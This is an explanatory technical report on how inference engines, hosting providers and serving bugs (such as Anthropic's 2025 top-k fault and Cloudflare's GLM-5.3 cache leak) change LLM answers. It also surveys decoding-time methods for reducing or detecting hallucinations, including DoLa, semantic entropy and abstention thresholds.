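Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes checks for other companies' services that run them. One tests tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to have a program run a search or some code. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the check sends a fixed set of conversations to a company's service and compares its tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures how closely the two services match in when they call a tool, and how many calls follow the required format.

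In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls and the version hosted by Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both had a valid format, so checking only the format would have missed the difference. Some variation is normal because the test ran at a temperature of 1.0, but Moonshot's own faster version made 1,984 calls, much closer to the count from its standard service.

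A chat template can also cause errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results on vLLM and advises users to download a version of Kimi K2 with an updated template. An old template can therefore cause tool-calling errors even when the weights are correct. The engine comparison by Pape and colleagues leaves out this source of error.

Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with its Kimi K2.6 model, reports that a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong decoding settings. Moonshot then enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service whenever the model reasons before answering. It still found widespread differences between its service and others, so it extended its checks to images, long calculations and programming. The long calculations are meant to expose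 caching faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it competes with the companies it checks. Its own service is also only a reference for how the model should behave, so an answer can match it and still be false. But the test prompts for tool calls are public, so others can repeat that check.

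### When a router chooses the company

Some services, such as OpenRouter, pass each request to one of several hosting companies. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They ran each sentence 100 times at a temperature of zero, using eight models and 33 hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time.

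Requiring all 100 runs to agree is a strict standard. If each run has a 1% chance of giving a sentence a different label, the chance that all 100 agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The figures show that exact repetition often fails, but they don't measure how often a single label would change.

For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within companies, so choosing one company would not have solved the problem. Changes in batch size or differences between a company's own servers could explain this. The same task was perfectly repeatable on the researchers' own hardware.

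*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) measured live services and found that a company could be good enough for one task but not for another, and that this changed over time. A single test is therefore a poor guide to how a service will perform on different work months later.

### When the engine refuses the request

An engine can also make a model look incapable without running it. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same tool request to four engines. A program can act directly on a structured tool call, but it needs extra software to find a call inside ordinary text. The table shows the results under the default settings.

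| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Text | Text | Refused | Text |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3 Mini | Refused | Text | Refused | Text |
| Gemma 3 270M | Refused | Text | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama rejected tool-calling requests to Phi-3 and Gemma because the models' templates didn't list support for tools. The test software saved each rejection as if it were an ordinary message from the model. Counting tool calls would have given both models a score of 0%, although neither had received the prompt. vLLM also rejected tool-calling requests, because the user has to switch on tool calling when starting the engine.

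When Tang and Zheng instead described the tools in the text of the prompt, Phi-3 made valid calls in an average of 38% of its turns. But Llama 3.2 scored 44% with written instructions alone, compared with 82% when the request also included the normal tool list. These percentages are rough because they come from only eight task instances per model, but the refusals don't depend on sampling.

If a search call fails, the program doesn't retrieve the facts, and the model may then give a false answer from memory. Tang and Zheng didn't test this, but an unexpected drop in the number of searches is a good reason to check the engine before blaming the model.

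### What a user can check

The prompt tokens are the easiest thing to check first. Many engines report how many tokens a prompt used, and some can list them. A user can apply the developer's template and tokenizer separately and compare the result with the engine's. One extra token at the start suggests the fault that Pape and colleagues found in Ollama and LMDeploy. The full list is a better check than the count where the engine provides it, because an engine could replace one token with another without changing the count.

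It is safer to state every sampling setting, including those that should have no effect, because an omitted setting may take a default from the engine, the model's files or the hosting company. Unless the developer recommends otherwise, this means setting the repetition penalty to 1.0 and the frequency and presence penalties to 0.

The record of any test should include the engine's version, the model file and the number format. Pape and colleagues tested Ollama 0.13.5, and Tang and Zheng tested 0.30.8, so neither study shows how the current version behaves. Users of a hosted model can record the company and the date. If they use a router, they can also record which company answered each request and whether the router retried it elsewhere.

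The most informative check is to run the same questions on a reference, such as the transformers library for a small model or the developer's own service for a large one. As in the comparisons of number formats, the useful figures are how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, with refusals counted separately. If 20 answers change, 10 in each direction, the engines are probably about equally accurate. If 16 get worse and 4 improve, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time, so the prompt tokens and penalties are the first things to compare.

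## What happens when the serving software is faulty?

A default such as Ollama's repetition penalty applies to every request, so anyone can find it by comparing the engine's output with a reference. Faults on a large provider's servers are harder to find because they may damage only a few percent of answers and vary from one request to the next.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in unusual detail. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, and their effects overlapped for about a week.

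### Three faults at once

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began misrouting some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread its load sent more short prompts to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

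Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original message, so some users got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The postmortem doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short prompts.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A feature meant to speed up the software occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear given the context. An English answer might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

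The remaining bug was in the code that selects the most probable tokens. It matters most for fabrication because the resulting output could be fluent.

### How the most probable token disappeared

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Engineers added a workaround and only later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision.

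The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to FP32 to make them faster. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 in FP32. An FP32 operation would rank the first token higher, but both values round to 0.4004 in BF16, so a BF16 operation would find a tie and might pick the second. In Anthropic's software, this kind of mismatch sometimes excluded the most probable token from selection.

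On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Since the cause seemed to be gone, the engineers also removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in an operation called approximate top-k.

Claude's models are so large that each one runs across tens of chips or more, and sorting every token's probability means moving data between them. Approximate top-k saves time by finding the most probable tokens without a full sort. It may miss a few of the least probable of these, which should hardly affect the text. But a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and leave out the most probable token.

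The error occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. User complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, so Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change anyway. They also found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been, so they switched to it and moved some other operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

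### Why a lost token can look like a fabrication

The postmortem doesn't report how many false statements there were, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose the network has three possible next tokens after "The capital of Australia is", and the faulty step drops the first.

| Next token | Network's probability | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.96 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.03 | 0.75 |
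| the | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Without the fault, the model answers "Sydney" about 3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never with greedy decoding. With the fault, it answers "Sydney" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time with greedy decoding. Following the usual advice to lower the temperature would therefore make the error more frequent. High confidence doesn't prevent the error either, because the bug removes the top token whether its probability is 0.5 or 0.999.

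A reader can't distinguish this "Sydney" from an ordinary fabrication, but retraining the network would not fix it.

In many positions, losing the top token would do no harm. If the top token is "large" and the runner-up is "big", the sentence means the same. If the model picks "the" in the example, it can still continue with "city of Canberra", provided the bug doesn't recur. The loss would do the most harm where only one token is right, such as in a name, a digit or a bracket in a program.

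Repeating the prompt may help to distinguish a fabrication from a server fault, because a fabrication with high probability tends to return, while an intermittent fault may not. But ordinary sampling and near-ties between tokens can also change the answer, so a wrong answer that disappears on the second attempt doesn't prove that the server was faulty.

### When the whole answer is nonsense

An earlier failure at OpenAI was far more visible. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving users nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024).

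OpenAI's status page *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the incident to a change meant to improve the user experience. Kernels produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations, so the model chose slightly wrong token numbers and the resulting words made no sense together.

OpenAI posted at 11:40 pm that it was investigating and at 11:47 pm that it had identified the issue. It declared ChatGPT normal again about seven and a half hours later. Anthropic's routing error lasted about a month before the first fix. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's status page doesn't show how long the fault had been running before the first notice. Still, it makes sense that a fault that turns whole answers into nonsense is easier to find than one that replaces an occasional word with a plausible alternative.

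### Requests that read the wrong memory

Two failures in 2026 involved the engine's cache of intermediate results. Large providers often split the work between two groups of machines. One group processes the prompt and builds the cache, a stage called prefill. The other, the decoding group, uses the cache to write the answer. The cache has to move quickly between the groups, and Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes software that copies it directly from one machine's memory to another's without involving the main processor.

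The Chinese company Zhipu AI ran into the first of these failures with its GLM-5 models. Users who ran the models as coding agents reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's technical post, attributes these problems to timing errors under heavy load.

When a request ended early, the decoding machines could give its cache space to a new request while the prefill machines were still writing to that space. The late data then overwrote part of the new request's cache. Zhipu fixed this by making the decoding machines wait for confirmation that no writing is under way before they reuse the space. A separate bug let the engine start computing before stored cache data had finished loading, which Zhipu fixed by making the computation wait.

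In both cases the network calculated with the wrong numbers, as if someone had altered the text it had already processed. This could happen even if the weights and the decoding rule were correct.

Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, had a more serious failure when it hosted GLM-5.3, a later model from the same family. From 27 August to 9 September 2026, 155 answers contained text from other customers' requests, according to *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026). All of them were responses to prompts longer than 681,280 tokens.

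Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3 to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on its prefill machines had room for only 681,280. The company knew about the gap before launch and expected the SGLang engine to reject longer prompts with an error. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) explains that the mismatch instead triggered an SGLang bug that exposed cache memory across requests. Engines usually don't erase this memory between requests, because overwriting it later is faster, so it can still hold an earlier customer's data.

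A user could also mistake such an answer for a hallucination, because a name or an amount from someone else's contract has no support in the user's own documents, although it may be accurate in the contract it came from. The user would then miss a leak of private data.

### Faults in the application around the model

Answers can also get worse when the engine works correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a new round of complaints to three changes in the company's programming tools and reports that the inference layer was unaffected.

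Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce long waits. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which, combined with other prompt changes, reduced coding quality. Anthropic reversed both choices after they turned out badly.

The remaining problem was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

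The model's probabilities may have been sound for the text it received, but that text no longer included the reasons for the model's earlier steps. Checking the temperature or the inference engine would not have revealed the cause.

### Why ordinary tests did not reveal the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, then tries the change on a small group of users. In 2025 these checks did not reveal the damage that users were reporting. One reason, according to the postmortem, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the model writes a wrong word during a calculation and then corrects it, a benchmark that grades only the final answer records no error.

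Benchmark scores are also noisy. If a model normally gets 80% of 500 questions right, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points. At the peak of 16% of requests, the score would fall by 1.6 points if one in ten affected answers changed from right to wrong. Detecting that drop four times out of five would take about 10,000 independent questions before the change and another 10,000 after it.

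A test can also miss a fault because it runs in the wrong place. A benchmark sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect that users' requests are going elsewhere. Zhipu's engineers could not reproduce its garbled text in a standard environment, and succeeded only after they simulated the live system and increased the load. In the Claude Code case, two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and it appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Cloudflare's tests relied on signals such as status codes, which show whether a request succeeded but not whether it returned someone else's text.

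Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. The complaints were also confusing, because each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change made that day.

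Some users had suspected companies of weakening their models on purpose at busy times. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't easily verify that. They could save a model's answers and compare them with later ones using a statistical test like the one by Gao and colleagues, but if they found a difference, they couldn't tell from the test what caused it.

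### Tests aimed at the faulty step

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users, which could catch a routing error.

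Critics wanted more direct tests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test for top-k could supply a list of numbers and check that top-k keeps the largest one. Neither sampling noise nor the model's ability to recover later would affect the result.

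The criticism is good, but a simple test might still have missed the bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations, and Anthropic's example of it gave correct results on ordinary processors. A useful test would have to run on TPUs, in the same configuration as the live service and at many batch sizes.

Zhipu monitors live answers using speculative decoding, which engines use to save time. A fast method proposes several tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects them. When the model accepts very few, the cache may not match the text, which is typical of garbled output. When it accepts nearly all of them, it may be stuck in a loop, since repetition is easy to predict. Zhipu's software stops an answer if the average accepted length is below 1.4 after 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate rises above 0.96.

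This monitor adds little overhead because the engine already produces the numbers it uses. It would probably miss a single fluent error such as "Sydney", because one such error would barely change the average over a long answer.

After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changed the tool's built-in instructions. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3%.

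Users have one advantage over the provider in finding such faults: they can read their own conversations. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify all of her claims. But a record of what the model did before and after a certain date gives engineers something more specific to investigate than a general complaint that the model has become worse.

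## Can fabrication be reduced or caught while the answer is being generated?

Even fault-free serving software will output a false statement if the trained model gives it a high probability. Several methods are designed to prevent this without changing the model's weights. Some adjust the scores before the decoding rule picks a token, while others check for signs of uncertainty so that the software can withhold a doubtful answer.

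### Comparing late layers with early ones

A network computes its scores in stages called layers. LLaMA-7B, a small model Meta released in 2023, has 32. Each layer adjusts the list of numbers it receives from the previous layer, and normally the network compares only the last layer's list with the vocabulary to produce logits.

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) also made this comparison at earlier layers. When LLaMA-7B answered that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986, the probabilities for easy words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, while those for the name and the year were still changing in the last few. They took this as a sign that later layers add factual knowledge to a prediction that already fits the grammar.

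DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", therefore favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last one:

score_i = log(q_last,i / q_early,i)

Here q_last,i and q_early,i are the probabilities of token i at the two layers, and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. At each step, the software picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, which is the min-p rule with b = 0.1. Without that rule, a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million could score higher than every sensible candidate.

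Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. Its last layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and the right answer, Olympia, 0.40, while an early layer gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.10. DoLa divides each last-layer probability by the early-layer one, which gives 1 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia, then rescales these to probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80. But if the later layers had raised Seattle instead, the same formula would have strengthened the mistake. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation the model learned in training.

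On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, so the gain could come from fewer false answers or fewer refusals, which the table shows separately.

| Model | False, normal | False, DoLa | "No comment", normal | "No comment", DoLa |
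|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.6% | 57.9% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.2% | 51.2% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 37.5% | 43.6% | 38.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 49.8% | 45.7% | 19.1% | 4.8% |

The 33B model had the largest gain on the combined score, but it gave more false answers with DoLa because it answered many questions that it declined without DoLa. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it had no comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide.

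DoLa increased the time per token by only 1% to 8%. It needs some tuning, because the best range of early layers differed between short answers and long passages, and picking a layer at random gave worse results than normal decoding. The main tests used base models from 2023. Post-training changes both the probabilities of today's chatbots and how often they abstain, so these results are weak evidence of how much DoLa would help them.

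### Comparing scores with and without the source

A model can also get an answer wrong when the right one is in the prompt. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

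Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the network twice at each step, once with the document and once without it. It then combines the two logits for each token:

z_i = (1 + α) × z_i,with − α × z_i,without

The number α sets the strength of the correction. For example, "Two" might have a logit of 4.0 and "Three" a logit of 1.0 without the document, and 3.0 and 2.5 with it. The document narrows the gap from 3.0 to 0.5, but "Two" still leads by 62% to 38%. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 2 × 3.0 − 4.0 = 2.0 for "Two" and 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 for "Three", which puts "Three" ahead by 88% to 12%.

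Shi and colleagues tested this on documents in which a random name replaced the right answer, so a model was marked correct only if it followed the document. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The larger version of FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, started higher and gained less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original documents its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to FLAN-T5's earlier training on those questions. Current chatbots are also instruction-tuned, so they may gain less than LLaMA did.

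The random names show that the method makes a model follow its source even when the source is wrong. The method can also cause errors when the source and the model's memory agree. Suppose an article about Australia mentions Perth several times. Asked for the capital, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 and Perth 0.001 without the article, and 0.90 and 0.05 with it. The article makes Perth 50 times as likely, so with α = 1 the formula gives a 75% chance of answering "Perth". AdaCAD, a 2024 variant, reduces this risk by using a smaller α when the two sets of probabilities are similar.

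### Steering the network's internal activity

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed the numbers inside the network instead of its final scores. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head relates the current token to earlier ones and produces a list of numbers. The researchers ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labeled true or false, and recorded every head's list at the end of the answer. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the list whether the answer is true.

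For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. For the best head, it was right on 83.3% of the answers held back for testing, compared with about 56% for always guessing "false".

To steer the model, the software selects the heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, it can find a "truthful" direction by subtracting the average list for false answers from the average list for true ones. If the averages were (1, 1) and (2, 1), the direction would be (1, 0). At every new token, the software adds this amount to the head's list:

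α × σ × θ

θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activity along it, and α sets the strength. With σ = 0.5 and α = 4, the software adds 2 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

Steering raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. There was a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which users have to balance by adjusting α. The steering directions also came from TruthfulQA, and the gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. Steering may therefore help a model avoid popular misconceptions more than other errors.

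Li and colleagues also report that the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. They see this as evidence that the network contains information about truth that its output doesn't reflect. The gap probably overstates how much of this information is missing from the output, because recognising a true statement is easier than producing one.

A model's internal activity may be more useful for detecting a problem than for correcting it. In the abstention experiments by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, adding a small network that used this activity helped, but amplifying parts of the activity hardly helped.

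### Voting among several answers

Users of a closed model can't change its layers or logits, but they can ask the same question several times. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) turned this into a decoding method that samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. If five solutions to a problem end in 18, 18, 26, 18 and 14, it returns 18. The method beat greedy decoding on all four models in the paper and needed no training.

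Voting has an advantage over greedy decoding because it counts whole answers, regardless of how they begin. In the cathedral question from Yeom and colleagues, voting would usually choose the cathedral if each of the correct openings led to the right name.

Majority voting over several sampled answers picks the most common one, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right 60% of the time. A majority of five samples is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 32% and 15%, so extra samples make the result worse.

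Votes are also hard to count when the answers are long texts. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, had GPT-5 write a project plan repeatedly until two successive versions were similar enough or it had made five attempts. GPT-5 rated the last version better than the first in 75 of 100 trials. This is weak evidence that agreement improves accuracy, because GPT-5 wrote the plans, measured their similarity and judged the result. The researchers also note that a stable answer can still be wrong.

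### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a set of free-text answers disagree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the idea, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it as a way to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. The software samples several answers, often ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, the entropy is

SE = −Σ p_k ln p_k

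where p_k is the share of the samples in group k. Suppose that six of ten answers name Canberra in various wordings, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. Without the grouping, ten different ways of saying "Canberra" would also give 2.30.

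The original method groups two answers together only if each implies the other, so it can separate answers that are both correct. For example, "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but not the other way round, so the two versions of Feynman's birthplace in the Thinking Machines experiment would form two groups.

Semantic entropy works best when a model's possible wrong answers are all about equally likely. If the model spread its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, ten samples would all give different dates about 88% of the time. The samples have to be drawn at a temperature above zero, because greedy decoding would give nearly the same answer each time.

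Long answers take more work to check because two accurate biographies of the same person will rarely match in every detail. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke long answers into separate claims and tested each one with its own questions and samples.

Researchers often rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.72 for semantic entropy on two Llama 2 models from 2023, so it ranked about 28% of such pairs the wrong way round.

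### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

An agreement check can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, usually sampling ten answers per question. Among questions that produced a hallucination, the share whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, as it is when every sample gives the same right answer.

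The table shows the AUROC of three detectors on answers from GPT-5.4. The second detector measures how similar the samples are without sorting them into groups, and the third uses token probabilities.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
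| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

On four of the seven tasks, semantic entropy was no better than guessing. This may be partly because the researchers grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, instead of checking whether the answers imply each other. Two summaries that differ in a single figure can easily count as the same under this method. The graded measure reached 0.750 on the financial summaries, which suggests that the samples differed in ways the groups didn't capture. The source texts also contained deliberately confusing names and numbers. The figure of 99% therefore probably overstates how often a model repeats exactly the same error, especially in ordinary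 work.

Still, one would expect large tuned models to repeat their errors, because Yeom and colleagues found that these models assign high probabilities to their wrong first tokens.

Disagreement isn't always a sign of error either. AmbigQA includes a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

### Adding token probabilities

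Token probabilities may show uncertainty even when the sampled answers look alike. The correct answer to one finance question was "December 15, 2022", but the model gave the year as 2021. The two dates are almost identical as text, but the model might have split probability between the two final digits.

Pawar and colleagues' token score, TopK, adds the average entropy among the few most probable candidates at each token to a measure of how much the model's average confidence varies between samples. When all the samples fell into one group, the typical score was higher for hallucinations than for other answers on six of the seven tasks. But depending on the task, between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median for the other answers, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a score with no useful information.

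Another approach trains classifiers on both the token probabilities and the differences in meaning between sampled answers. The best version came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 combinations of model and task, and came within 0.05 of the top score in 20. It needs labelled examples from the same kind of task. CoCoA, an existing method, works without such examples by multiplying an answer's token-level uncertainty by its average difference in meaning from the other samples. It came first on AmbigQA with all four models.

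These rankings are uncertain because each task had at most 200 questions and the leading method was never clearly ahead of all the others. The best sampling temperature also varied by task. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 improved the combined classifiers' average AUROC from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA, but lowered it from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA.

### Blocking the first answer

Abdeen and colleagues' method, diversion decoding, tests how strongly a model returns to its first answer. The software generates a greedy answer, then runs the question again and replaces any token that would lead to a similar answer with the next most probable one that would not.

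In one example, a Llama model must name the capital of France without using "Paris". It keeps producing other versions of the name, including "Par-ee". When asked for the last US state to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switches from Mississippi to Utah after only two rejections, which suggests that it was less certain of that answer.

A classifier then estimates whether the first answer was wrong, using six features of this process, such as the number of rejected tokens and their probabilities. The researchers trained it on 1,300 trivia questions and tested it on 3,600 others. It reached an AUROC of 0.747 on the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and 0.785 on the 13-billion-weight version, compared with 0.719 and 0.721 for semantic entropy. The method typically generated 3.6 times as many tokens as the first answer alone, compared with ten times as many for semantic entropy.

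The comparison somewhat favours diversion decoding, because its classifier was trained on labelled trivia questions, while semantic entropy used no labels. Both models are also old, and the test covers only short factual answers. A model that gives a false answer a very high probability would probably be hard to divert from it, as it is with "Paris", so diversion decoding is likely to miss many of the same errors as an agreement check.

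### What the methods cost

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding Memories* that agreement checks often take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer. Much of that computation is repeated. For example, several answers about Brazil's capital may begin "The capital of Brazil is", and the network's scores should be the same each time, apart from rounding. Their software stores the scores and reuses them until a sample's wording differs. It also lowers the temperature for words that matter little to the meaning, so that more of the text matches. Gao and colleagues report that this makes sampling up to three times as fast without making detection worse.

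| Method | Extra computation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between layers | 1% to 8% more time per token | Access to the layers |
| Context-aware decoding | A second run of the network at each token | Logits with and without the document |
| Steering | Very little | Access to the attention heads, and labelled answers |
| Voting | One full answer per sample | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, plus the grouping | Text, and a way to compare meanings |
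| Combined classifier | About the same as semantic entropy | Token probabilities and labelled answers |
| Diversion decoding | About 3.6 times the tokens | Token probabilities, control over each token, and labelled answers |

The methods that take the least compute also need the most access to the model's internals. People who run open-weight models can contrast layers or steer attention heads themselves, but users of a closed model depend on the provider to do it.

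Interfaces that return token probabilities may also limit the number of candidates they return for each token. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one, so the entropy part of the TopK score was always zero. On the finance and law questions, increasing the number of candidates from one to three raised the score's AUROC from 0.621 to 0.721.

Agreement checks can also delay the answer. The model can generate the samples at the same time, but the software can't compare them until they are finished. A chatbot that displays each word as the model produces it would show the user a false answer before the check could catch it.

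### Declining to answer when confidence is low

A detector prevents a fabrication only if the software acts on its score. The simplest rule is to withhold every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also withholds more correct answers.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. At one threshold, the detector flags 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The software then withholds 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and the error rate among the remaining 900 falls from 20% to about 16%. At a stricter threshold, the detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, so the software withholds 120 of each, and the error rate among the remaining 760 is about 11%.

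If the same model got only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the stricter threshold would withhold 30 wrong answers and about 143 right ones. Abstention therefore withholds more right answers for each wrong one when the questions are easy.

A stricter threshold also helps more on some tasks than on others. When Pawar and colleagues allowed false alarms on 15% of right answers instead of 5%, their detectors caught many more hallucinations on the finance and law questions, SQuAD and the cheques, but hardly any more on the financial summaries and long documents.

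An uncertainty score, such as an entropy of 0.90, doesn't by itself show how likely an answer is to be wrong. To estimate that, the developer has to run labelled questions from the intended task and count how often answers with similar scores are wrong. That calibration may no longer hold if the model or temperature changes.

The software can respond to a flagged answer by searching for a source or passing the question to a person, instead of discarding the answer. Either can supply a fact that the model never learned. But a confident error that isn't flagged won't get this check.
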